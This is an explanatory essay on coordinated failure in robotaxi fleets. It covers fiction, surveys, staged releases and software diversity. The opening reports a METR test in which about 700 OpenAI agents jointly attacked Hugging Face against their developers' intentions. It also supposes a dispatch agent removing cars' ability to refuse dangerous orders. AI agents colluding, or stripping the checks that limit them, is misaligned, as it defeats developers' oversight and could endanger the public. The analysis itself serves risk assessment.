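General-purpose agents have already acted together against their developers' intentions. During a test, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

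This applies to vehicles in one respect. Copies of a general agent can share information and work towards a common aim without a human telling them to, and isolating them from each other is harder than it looks. An operator that used many agents to run dispatch or write driving software would have reason to check for the same behaviour.

The comparison is much weaker for the network that drives a car. The agents in the test could write to a shared message board, and their work was planning, writing code and breaking into computers. A driving network produces a path for one vehicle and has no comparable way to discuss a plan. The attack also took several days and happened on computers, where a failed attempt has few consequences and an agent can try again. On a street, people would see a car behaving strangely. The finding also can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack by a dispatch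 agent, because that agent would have a different task and different safeguards.

The outages of November 2026 are much weaker evidence. Within about a week, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other organisations, and some people suspected AI agents. But FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?* reports that Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and ruled out AI agents, the Federal Aviation Administration traced its trouble to a router replacement, and Chase blamed a software bug. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* calls these three incidents unrelated.

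The technology executive T.J. Marlin doubted that the failures were a coincidence, telling the Los Angeles Times for *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that so many of them suggested a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. The organisations have an interest in playing down their failures, so their statements do not settle the matter, but suspicion about the timing is not evidence that AI agents acted together.

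A less dramatic link to AI, through hurried repairs, has better support. Senator Mark Warner said that AI finds weaknesses in so many systems at once that companies feel pressure to fix them all immediately. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian, likewise describes hurried repairs as a cause of accidental failures. If a hurried repair caused a robotaxi fleet to fail, that would be a common-cause failure, with no coordination by the AI.

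### Where the two sides disagree

People who dismiss the scenario have a good case, given how today's cars work. A driving network has no task beyond driving, does not choose the car's destination and has no private channel to other cars. Koopman told Fortune that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, so a confused fleet is more likely to stop than to act together. The known incidents fit this view, since shared rules and services can explain the honking, blocked streets and stoppages.

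People who worry about the scenario may accept all of that but object that it describes only the network in the car. The five missing conditions are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 10 chance of being present. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000. But a company that puts a general agent in charge of dispatch supplies the knowledge, the channel and some of the authority in a single decision. Only a harmful goal and enough time would then be missing, and with the same numbers, the chance of both being present would be 1 in 100.

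Both positions can be correct, because they concern different systems. The remaining disagreement is about how much authority companies will give to general agents, and whether the limits on that authority will be outside the agents' control. A dispatch agent could cause serious congestion but would have difficulty causing a deliberate collision if each car can refuse dangerous instructions. But if the agent could also approve new driving software, it could remove that ability.

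## How has fiction shaped public fears of driverless fleets?

Stories about vehicles that attack people are decades older than robotaxis. In many, the vehicles act together on purpose, which no real fleet is known to have done. Sometimes the vehicles themselves decide to do harm, and sometimes a central computer or hackers command them.

A real driverless car went out of control ten years before the earliest story discussed here. According to Time's *Science* column, an empty car weaved down Broadway in New York in 1925 while its inventor's team controlled it by radio. A man on the running board reached for the steering wheel too late, and the car hit another car full of cameramen.

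### Vehicles with wills of their own

In David H. Keller's "The Living Machine" (1935), an inventor builds a car that drives itself and obeys spoken directions. It sells well, and accidents fall. The Computer History Museum's *Where to?* quotes the hopeful part of the story, in which old people cross the continent in their own cars and blind people can travel safely for the first time. Then a mechanic notices that the cars have come to life. They race out of control along the highways, chase pedestrians and kill children. Keller's plot already contains the basic worry about fleets, that people will widely adopt one invention because it is safer than human drivers, and then many copies of it will go wrong.

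Isaac Asimov's "Sally" (1953) takes place in 2057, when the law allows only cars with artificial "positronic" brains. A caretaker named Jake looks after 51 retired cars on a farm. A businessman, Raymond Gellhorn, wants to steal their brains and forces Jake at gunpoint onto a bus he has crudely wired so that he can control it. The cars chase the bus, surround it and signal to it until it opens a door and Jake falls out. The bus drives off with Gellhorn, whose body turns up in a ditch the next morning with tyre marks on it. Jake stops trusting his cars and wonders what would happen if all the world's cars realised that people had enslaved them.

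Asimov's cars coordinate without a central controller by honking, slamming their doors and misfiring their engines. Waymo cars also honked at each other in a San Francisco car park, but each was only following a rule about reversing vehicles.

In Stephen King's "Trucks" (1973), driverless trucks trap a few people in a truck stop and run down anyone who leaves. When the trucks run low on fuel, one of them sounds its horn in Morse code to demand more, and the survivors have to work the pumps. King never explains why the trucks came to life. In *Maximum Overdrive*, the 1986 film he directed from the story, machines of every kind attack as the Earth passes through a comet's tail, including a drawbridge that rises with traffic on it. The need for fuel is the most realistic part of both versions. A robotaxi fleet also depends on people and depots to keep it running, as was clear when Waymo's cars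 ran out of charge on 4 July 2026.

A few writers attributed the danger to malfunction rather than malice. In Mason's *Road Stop*, a story from the early 1960s, an attendant at an automated roadside stop tells two customers about the Traveler, a driverless car that has become a ghost story like the Flying Dutchman. The attendant blames the machinery of twenty or thirty years earlier, which sometimes went wrong.

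### One mind commanding many machines

The film *I, Robot* (2004) comes closer to the structure of a modern fleet. A company sells household robots called NS-5s, which receive software updates over a permanent link to its headquarters. The company's central computer, VIKI, concludes that it must control people to protect them from themselves, and it uses the link to turn the NS-5s against them. The robots order people to stay at home and attack those who resist. They also destroy older robots that VIKI does not control, which try to defend people. The NS-5s stop attacking as soon as the hero destroys VIKI.

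Vehicles have a smaller part in the film. In one scene, two of the company's driverless trucks close in on the hero's self-driving car in a tunnel and release robots that leap onto it. He escapes by taking the wheel. VIKI meets all five conditions for coordinated harm, including a goal of its own and authority over every robot. The film also shows why it helps to have machines that don't share the same link.

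In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer named Matthew Sobol leaves behind a program that isn't conscious but monitors the news and activates when it finds reports of his death. A driverless Hummer attacks the officers who try to search Sobol's estate, and the program later recruits human followers over the internet and commands packs of driverless cars. Sobol chose its goal and wrote its instructions in advance, so *Daemon* is partly about a human who attacks people after his death. The novel avoids the hardest question about a rogue AI, which is how such an AI would acquire a harmful goal.

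In Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos infects machines through their networks. For months, people see only scattered malfunctions and treat them as unrelated. Then Archos turns the machines on humanity all at once, and cars hunt pedestrians through the streets. A shared driving fault can go unnoticed across several cities in a similar way, although the malfunctions in the novel are deliberate rehearsals.

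### Human attackers

In *The Fate of the Furious* (2017), a hacker named Cipher wants to steal a briefcase of nuclear launch codes from the Russian defence minister, whose convoy is driving through New York. Her team, working from an aircraft, takes control of cars across the area, including parked cars and cars with helpless drivers inside. Many chase the convoy, while others roll out of the upper floors of a car park and fall onto the road to block its way.

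Charlie Miller, one of the two researchers who took over a Jeep in 2015, said when the film came out that Cipher's team was too small to hack so many cars at once. The team's size would matter less if all the cars had the same weakness, but the film's cars are of many makes.

*Leave the World Behind* (2023) follows two families on Long Island during a cyberattack on the United States. According to Netflix Tudum's *The One with the Apocalypse* (2023), the internet fails, cargo ships drift towards land, planes fall from the sky, and self-driving Teslas crash into one another. The Mary Sue's *Tesla scene in Leave the World Behind* describes how Amanda, a main character, finds the road blocked by wrecked Teslas and sees another coming straight for her family's parked car. She moves the car just in time, and the Tesla hits the growing pile at full force without changing course. More follow, and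 as she dodges them on the way out, the camera rises to show wrecks stretching for miles.

Sam Esmail, who wrote and directed the film, added the scene, which is not in Rumaan Alam's novel. The attackers crash the cars to block the highway, although stopping them across all the lanes would also have blocked it.

Dexerto's *What did Elon Musk say about Leave the World Behind?* reports that Musk replied to a clip of the scene by saying Teslas could charge from solar panels even if the world went "fully Mad Max" and petrol ran out. He did not address hacking, although he had warned of fleet-wide hacks in 2017. One viewer objected that Tesla's software brakes to avoid a crash. The objection is fair if the attackers only sent the cars to a destination, but not if they replaced or disabled the braking software. Days after the film's release, Tesla recalled two million cars over a defect in Autopilot,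 its driver-assistance system, but the recall was unrelated to hacking.

### What people say they fear

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. In the survey, 71 percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

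Surveys that ask for reasons find that technical failure is among the main ones. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) gives the answers of 1,112 American adult citizens in May 2026, of whom 69 percent were very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars. YouGov also asked them to choose, from a list, the disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a human driver:

| Disadvantage | Share who chose it |
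|---|---|
| Faults in the technology | 59% |
| Drivers losing their jobs | 59% |
| Trouble coping with the unexpected | 53% |
| Nobody in the car to help | 49% |
| Confusion over liability after accidents | 40% |
| Limited ability to adjust the route | 36% |
| Overly cautious driving | 13% |

YouGov's list did not include hacking, but large majorities express concern when pollsters ask about it directly. RunSafe Security surveyed 2,000 drivers in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2025 and found that 76 percent worried that a cyber intrusion could cause an accident or endanger their lives. The question concerned connected cars in general, and RunSafe sells protection against such attacks. Industry Today reports a Texas survey about robotaxis in which 67 percent feared cybersecurity threats, including hacking, and 70 percent worried about software glitches such as braking for no reason.

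An undated Automotive Fleet report gives similar results from a survey of 1,567 American car owners and drivers by the consulting firm AlixPartners. Of those surveyed, 84 percent were concerned about software malfunctions, 80 percent about hardware failure and 77 percent about cybersecurity. People who say a listed danger worries them may not think about it often, so the survey shows that hacking seems plausible to most people, but not that it is the main source of their discomfort.

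In its annual survey, designed to represent the American population, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) also found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. Between 2019 and 2025, people grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars. A general fear of centrally controlled machines would probably affect trains too, so something about cars or city streets must explain at least part of the difference.

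None of these results separates fear of one car crashing from fear of a whole fleet failing together. Someone worried about malfunctions may have either in mind, and someone worried about hacking may be thinking of a thief unlocking one car. Public fear of systemic risk remains largely unmeasured.

### Did fiction cause the fear?

There is little direct evidence on how fiction has shaped fears of driverless fleets, and no well-known experiment has tested whether a film about a hijacked fleet makes people more afraid of robotaxis. The closest research is on robots and weapons, and its findings are mixed.

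Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had watched more films about armed artificial intelligence tended to oppose autonomous weapons more strongly. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust such weapons may remember those films better or choose to watch them. In a field experiment published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel found that a humanlike robot seemed less eerie to people who had read a science-fiction story before meeting it. Adam Waytz and colleagues reported in 2014 that people trusted a simulated driverless car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. A car can therefore seem alive without being frightening, unlike King's trucks.

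Fiction and advertising have also presented driverless cars as attractive for most of a century. General Motors showed visitors to the 1939 New York World's Fair a model landscape with 10,000 moving cars on automatic highways. A 1956 magazine advertisement showed a family playing dominoes while their car drove itself. Later examples include Herbie, the affectionate Volkswagen in *The Love Bug*, and KITT, the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider*. Fiction could therefore make a person more or less afraid of driverless cars, depending on which stories they remember.

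Annual surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, show no obvious effect from *Leave the World Behind*, which came out in December 2023. The share of drivers afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023, before the film's release, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. It then fell to 66 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in January 2025, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

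These surveys could easily miss a small effect. With about 1,000 people in each, a change of less than about four points could be due to chance, and other events may have hidden the film's influence. Researchers could test this better by showing the Tesla scene to one randomly chosen group and a neutral clip to another. If 60 percent of the second group were afraid, they would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point rise.

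The evidence that real crashes raised fear is stronger than the evidence for fiction. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, reported a 2018 AAA survey in which 73 percent of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The figure was 63 percent in late 2017, before several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. The timing is consistent with crashes raising fear, but the comparison has no control group and cannot separate the effect of the crashes from the effect of their coverage.

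Americans' enthusiasm for driverless cars rose after the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25 percent of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025, before the stoppages. By May 2026, the share had risen to 32 percent. Robotaxis had spread to more cities in the meantime, so enthusiasm might have risen even more without the stoppages.

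Lack of control is another possible cause. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by Cox Automotive, a car-trade services company, in which most Americans wanted the option of taking the wheel. In YouGov's May survey, 81 percent said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, compared with 29 percent in a driverless car. Passengers don't steer in either case, so a wish to steer cannot explain most of that gap. People seem to want a human in control even if it is somebody else. They can speak to a human driver, who also has a personal reason to avoid a crash.

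Direct experience appears to shape people's fears of driverless cars more than imagination does. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Part of this difference must come from self-selection, because frightened people avoid robotaxis. Cox partly avoided this problem by asking riders how their own views had changed, and 83 percent said their perception had improved. However, this result still excludes the people who were too afraid to ride.

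The surveys differ on how many such riders there are. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 percent of Cox's respondents had used a robotaxi, whereas Pew found 5 percent and YouGov 4. Pew Research Center (2026) may have lowered its figure slightly by asking "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", since someone who had done so once might answer no. YouGov's similar result still suggests that Cox's figure is too high for the country as a whole.

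AAA Western and Central New York's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports that 53 percent of American drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, even though 74 percent had heard of them.

Differences between countries also count against fiction as the main cause, since Hollywood films reach audiences in Singapore, the United States and Britain alike. In late 2026, 43 percent of people in Singapore would have felt comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 31 percent in the United States and 20 percent in Britain, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy, and Auto Express reports that job losses were their greatest concern.

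Fiction probably influences how people picture the danger more than how many people fear it. Some German motoring and technology journalists have borrowed from dystopian science fiction to present autonomous driving as a loss of control or a robot uprising. Readers who don't know the fiction can pick up the same images from this coverage. This is a plausible influence on public fears, but nobody has measured its size.

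### How the plots compare with real failures

Plots tend to involve malice and speed because a film needs an enemy and a chase, and cars waiting at a junction for remote advice provide neither. The next table compares these stories with the closest recorded events.

| Story | Why the vehicles do harm | Nearest real event | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Living Machine" | They come to life | Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses | A software fault, with no wish to harm |
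| "Sally" | They rescue their human caretaker from a thief | Waymo cars that honked at each other | A rule about reversing vehicles, with no plan |
| "Trucks" | King gives no reason | Waymo cars that ran out of charge in a jam | The cars blocked people in but did not attack |
| *I, Robot* | A central computer takes command | A faulty software release that reached a whole fleet | Nobody intended the fault |
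| *Robopocalypse* | An AI infects them | OpenAI agents that joined an attack on Hugging Face | Computers were the target, not people |
| *The Fate of the Furious* | Hackers steer them | Researchers' takeover of a Jeep | One car, with the driver's agreement |
| *Leave the World Behind* | Attackers crash them | The San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages | No known attack, and the cars stopped |

The real events were mostly slower than the fictional ones. For months, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and they caused trouble for hours during the San Francisco blackout. Viewers who expect a sudden attack may not recognise a systemic failure made up of many small violations in different cities.

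Some writers foresaw that whoever controls the shared system can control every vehicle in it. In Robert Heinlein's novel *Methuselah's Children* (1941), control centres supervise automated roads, and the fugitives must break through a fence to reach an ordinary road. In *Minority Report* (2002), the police lock a suspect inside his automated vehicle and send it back to their headquarters. The vehicle is working as its designers intended. The scene raises the question of who may legitimately give orders to all the cars, which stories about rogue machines and hackers tend to obscure. *I, Robot* also shows that an update link can carry harmful commands as easily as improvements.

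Almost no popular story anticipated that driverless cars could cause harm by being too cautious. In San Francisco, cars blocked streets because they stopped to request confirmation that it was safe to continue. Overly cautious driving ranked near the bottom of YouGov's list of disadvantages, at 13 percent, and Marketplace reports that 27 percent of Cox's respondents thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant. Most of them were probably imagining a slow ride rather than a fleet stopping in front of a fire engine.

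## How can a bad software release be kept from reaching the whole fleet?

A software update can carry a developer's mistake to every car in a fleet. Signatures on updates don't prevent this, because the developer signs the faulty release too. Developers therefore test each release before sending it out, and they can limit how many cars receive it at first.

### From training to the road

After engineers retrain a network or change other parts of the driving system, they first test the candidate release in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo did this before it started driverless service in a new operational design domain. Engineers chose traffic scenarios for the domain, ran the candidate through each one and scored it for collisions and serious injuries. They then combined the scores and checked them against acceptance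 criteria.

A simulator can repeat dangerous situations thousands of times, but only those someone thought to include. Recordings of real drives help fill the gaps. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries, some of whom described replaying such recordings or building new scenarios from them. After a car passes a stopped school bus, for example, engineers can add the scene to the test set so every later version has to handle it. But the other road users in a replay always do what they did in the original drive, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old, the car behind will not react.

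A simulation of the software alone cannot reveal a failing part or a delay between components. Testers therefore also run the software on real hardware and in a complete vehicle, first on closed courses and then on public roads. They don't always follow this order, and they may return to simulation when the software or the scenarios change. Waymo also used its test track to check its simulator. It ran the same software on the track and in the simulator and compared the results, because a pass in simulation means little if the simulator is wrong.

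Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Waymo (2025) bases its approval on twelve criteria because it thinks no single measure is sufficient, and it acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make this decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as approval guidelines. The specialists Song and colleagues interviewed had no universal threshold either and relied partly on judgement. After approval, Waymo keeps checking whether its cars meet the measures it used to make the decision, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

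Published accounts like these explain companies' methods better than the limits they set on risk. The nine companies in the interviews are anonymous. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW released its level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, but warns that its examples are not fully realistic, particularly the numbers. The examples therefore show how BMW reasons about risk, but not how much risk it accepted.

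Waymo's August 2025 release reached the road with the school-bus fault despite whatever testing the company did. No set of tests will catch every fault, so it matters how many cars receive a release before anyone knows how it performs.

### A staged release, worked through

In a staged release, the operator gives new software to a few vehicles first and to the rest only if those perform well. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, and a new release contains a fault that causes one serious event per 100,000 miles. If every car receives the release at once, the fleet drives 450,000 miles and has about 4.5 serious events a day.

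If the operator starts with 1 percent of the fleet, 30 cars drive 4,500 miles a day. They have an event every 22 days on average. The chance of seeing at least one event within t days is

1 − e^(−0.045t)

This reaches 95 percent only after about 67 days. An operator that wants to release software every month cannot wait that long.

The next table repeats the calculation for more common and rarer faults.

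| Miles per event | Days until 30 cars have a 95% chance of an event | Chance that 30 cars have an event within a week | Events a day if all 3,000 cars have the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Under 1 | Over 99% | 450 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 96% | 45 |
| 100,000 | 67 | 27% | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 666 | 3% | 0.45 |

A small first stage catches frequent faults quickly but takes longer to catch rare ones, so adding a larger second stage helps. If the release runs on 1 percent of the cars for a week and then on 10 percent for another week, the chance of having seen the fault in the example rises from 27 percent after the first week to 97 percent after the second.

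Staging also limits the harm while engineers investigate. If they need a week to trace the first event to the new release, the full fleet would have about 31 more events in that time, while 300 cars would have about three.

The example makes a fault look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes that the old software never causes such an event and that one event is enough to reveal the fault. Injury crashes happen with any software. Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles, and a release that doubled it would be a serious failure. But an operator would need about 13 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The full fleet in the example would drive that far in a month, while 30 cars would take about eight years.

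Injuries are therefore too rare to reveal a bad release during a small rollout stage. The operator needs more common warning signs, such as hard braking, near misses and requests for remote assistance. These are useful only if they increase with the danger, and sometimes they don't. For example, if the software wrongly classifies passing a school bus as allowed, the car passes without braking hard or requesting assistance.

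### Faults that wait for a trigger

Some faults don't appear during a staged release because nothing triggers them. Thirty cars running new software in July will rarely encounter a school bus, and a test in a dry month won't show how the software handles floods. Choosing the 30 cars from several cities helps with triggers that depend on place, such as local road layouts, but it can't ensure that the test includes a citywide blackout.

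Other faults appear only when many cars have the software. In the earlier example of a blackout, 1,000 cars that each asked for help every 10 minutes overwhelmed 12 staff. If only the 10 cars in a 1 percent stage had followed that rule, they would have sent fewer than 60 requests an hour, and the staff would have answered them without delay. The operator could have watched the first stage in a real blackout and still concluded that the rule was sound.

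A gradual rollout may also give little warning. Waymo's school-bus fault caused its first known violation after most of the fleet already had the release. Engineers can find such a fault early only by staging the situation that triggers it, in a simulator or on a closed course, so they have to think of that situation first.

### What CrowdStrike sent to every machine

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen when an update isn't released in stages. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. The company releases new versions of the program infrequently, but it much more often sends out small data files that tell the program what to look for, so that customers are protected against new attacks.

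CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced into the program in February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, partly because every early rule and every test, including the fixed set of 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

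On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that did require a particular value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that 21 values would be available. When the program on a customer's machine tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list into memory it was not allowed to access. The program runs in the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

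The CrowdStrike file was available for 78 minutes. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, that was long enough to crash more than eight million devices.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, beginning with its own computers (CrowdStrike, 2024), but it did not do the same with the data files. If the company had sent the file to one machine in a hundred and waited, about 80,000 of those eight million computers would have crashed, and it would have noticed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike now sends each data file to successively larger groups of machines, waits between groups, and withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the files.

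The faulty code had been on customers' machines for months without causing trouble, because the data file that triggered the fault did not exist until July. Releasing the data file in stages would therefore have revealed the fault, but releasing the program in stages could not have.

Robotaxis receive data, such as maps, road closures and weather limits, as well as programs. Operators have good reason to send this data quickly. Waymo changed the maps of its whole fleet within a day after a car drove into a flood, and a month of testing would have left the other cars exposed. But even an urgent file can go to a few cars ten minutes before the rest. That would barely delay a flood warning, and it would catch a file that disables every computer that opens it, though not a subtler error such as a map that directs cars the wrong way along a rarely used street.

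### Going back to the old version

If a stage reveals a fault, the operator can roll back the release by returning the cars to their previous software. The main difficulty, as CrowdStrike's experience shows, is that withdrawing a faulty file protects computers that have not yet received it but does not repair those that have already crashed. It took until 29 July, ten days after the outage, for about 99 percent of installations of the affected type to come back online.

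A rollback works only if the car can still carry it out. Engineers can store the previous version in the car, along with a small separate program that can restore it automatically, without contacting the backend, if the new version fails to start.

A driving fault is harder to handle automatically, because the car starts normally and appears to work. The operator has to detect the fault from the behaviour of many cars. It could, for instance, set a limit for each warning sign and roll back the release if the cars exceed it. Strict limits produce false alarms. Suppose an operator watches 50 measures, and each has a 1 percent chance of crossing its limit during a stage even when the release has no fault. If the measures vary independently, about 39 percent of good releases would set off at least one alarm. Looser limits would avoid this, but a real fault would take longer to detect.

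Rolling back may also bring back a security flaw or another fault that the new release fixed. A system such as Uptane prevents cars from installing old software, so the developer has to approve the old version again and issue it as a new release. And a car cannot safely replace its driving software while driving, so even a fast rollback has to wait until each car has parked.

### What UN Regulation 156 requires

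The UN (2021) set minimum rules for software updates in Regulation 156, which took effect on 22 January 2021. It covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that allow software updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the regulation as audit-based, like Regulation 155 on cybersecurity. The approval authority examines how the manufacturer manages updates and can issue a certificate valid for up to three years. The European Union is phasing in the rules between 2022 and 2029. The United States has not adopted them, so they don't govern Waymo's American fleet.

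For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with their last known software and hardware. The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed internal checks, and must protect updates against tampering.

Wireless updates have further conditions. A vehicle may install one only if it has enough power to finish and to recover if something goes wrong. If installing an update while the vehicle is moving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent the vehicle from being driven during installation. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore its previous version or enter a safe state.

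These rules deal mainly with updates that go wrong during installation. Waymo's school-bus release installed correctly, but the vehicles then drove badly, and the duty to restore the old version does not clearly cover that case. The regulation also does not require staged releases or limit how many vehicles may receive an update at once. It does require appropriate methods for checking software, so an authority could ask about staging during its audit, but the regulation does not require the authority to ask.

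In November 2025, the UN's forum for vehicle rules sent amendments to a vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). The duties described here come from the regulation's original text.

### Different software in one fleet

An operator can also accept that some faults will get through and keep any one of them from reaching every car. The cheapest way is to leave part of the fleet on the previous release for a while after the new one has passed its stages. If the new release proves faulty, those cars can keep working. They also provide a fair comparison, because they drive in the same weather and traffic as the others.

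Running two releases in the fleet protects only against faults that the releases don't share. Cars still on the older software would have escaped the school-bus fault, which arrived with one update. But Waymo's flood recall covered two generations of its driving system, so the differences between them did not protect against that fault.

In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams independently write programs for the same task. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the teams are expected to make different mistakes, so with three programs, two can outvote the one that is wrong. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much.

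All of this depends on separate teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment they published in 1986.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it.

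They then ran all 27 versions on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted. The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 in all were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

But they often failed together. More than one version failed in 1,255 of the test cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once. If the failures were independent, one would expect only about 127 cases with multiple failures, given how often each version failed. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

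The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in theory but unreliable when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one overlooked a way for three points to lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more versions, and these common faults involved both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

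The counts also show that diversity helped a great deal. When one version failed on a test, any other version had on average a 1.8 percent chance of failing on the same test. That is about 36 times the roughly 0.05 percent expected if failures were independent, but far below the 100 percent expected of identical copies. The comparison with copies is more relevant to a robotaxi fleet, whose cars run identical software today.

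The result was controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. The experiment was limited to programs of at most 1,004 lines, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. After analyzing the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

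Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could confirm independence at the level required of systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count. An operator therefore cannot trust a joint failure rate calculated by multiplying two small failure rates.

### Would separately trained networks differ enough?

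Neural networks can fail together because of how they are trained. If two networks are trained on the same recordings, and those include no overturned lorries at night, both lack training on that case. Networks trained from one teacher model may share its errors, as Waymo's student networks could. Training the same network again from a different random starting point changes many details but does not supply the missing examples. Independent failures are more plausible if two companies have built their networks using different sensors, recordings and simulators.

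An operator can measure how much two networks' failures overlap, as Knight and Leveson did. Suppose each network fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. If the failures were independent, they would fail together in about one scenario. If they fail together in 40, then each network shares 40 percent of its failures with the other, and a fleet divided between them is much less protected than it appears. The measurement covers only the scenarios in the test set, so it is weak evidence about situations that neither developer foresaw.

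Voting is also harder for driving than for radar data. Each test in the experiment had one correct set of answers, but on the road more than one action may be right. For example, one network may plan to pass a parked van on the left while another plans to wait behind it. If a third plans to slow down, there is no majority, and averaging the paths could steer the car into the van. Giving different systems to different cars is simpler because it requires no vote.

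### What diversity costs

Developing N independent versions costs about N times as much as developing one. Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions. This may revive interest in the idea, but if one language model writes all the versions, it could well repeat the same errors in each. Code is also only part of the cost of a driving system, which needs recordings, sensors and extensive testing.

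Each system in a mixed fleet also gathers experience more slowly. If 3,000 cars are divided equally between two systems, each system drives half the miles, so its rare faults take twice as long to appear. The operator also has more faults to find. If each system has ten hidden faults and two of these are common to both, the operator has 18 to find instead of ten, although 16 of them can affect only half of the fleet.

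Dividing the fleet between two driving systems makes the worst case smaller. Suppose each system has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that stops every car using it. In the second and third rows of the next table, each of two systems drives half of the 3,000 cars.

| Fleet | Yearly chance that 1,500 cars stop | Yearly chance that all 3,000 stop | Average number stopped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
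| One system | None | 1% | 30 |
| Two systems, independent faults | 1.98% | 0.01% | 30 |
| Two systems, 10% of faults shared | 1.8% | 0.1% | 30 |

Diversity makes stoppages nearly twice as frequent but, even with some shared faults, makes a complete stoppage a tenth as likely. It does not reduce the average number of stopped cars, so it is worthwhile only if stopping 3,000 cars does more than twice the harm of stopping 1,500. It often would, because the queue for remote assistance grows suddenly once staff fall behind, and doubling the number of stopped cars can make a blocked two-lane road about four times as likely. The harm from school-bus violations grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars, so diversity would do little to reduce it.

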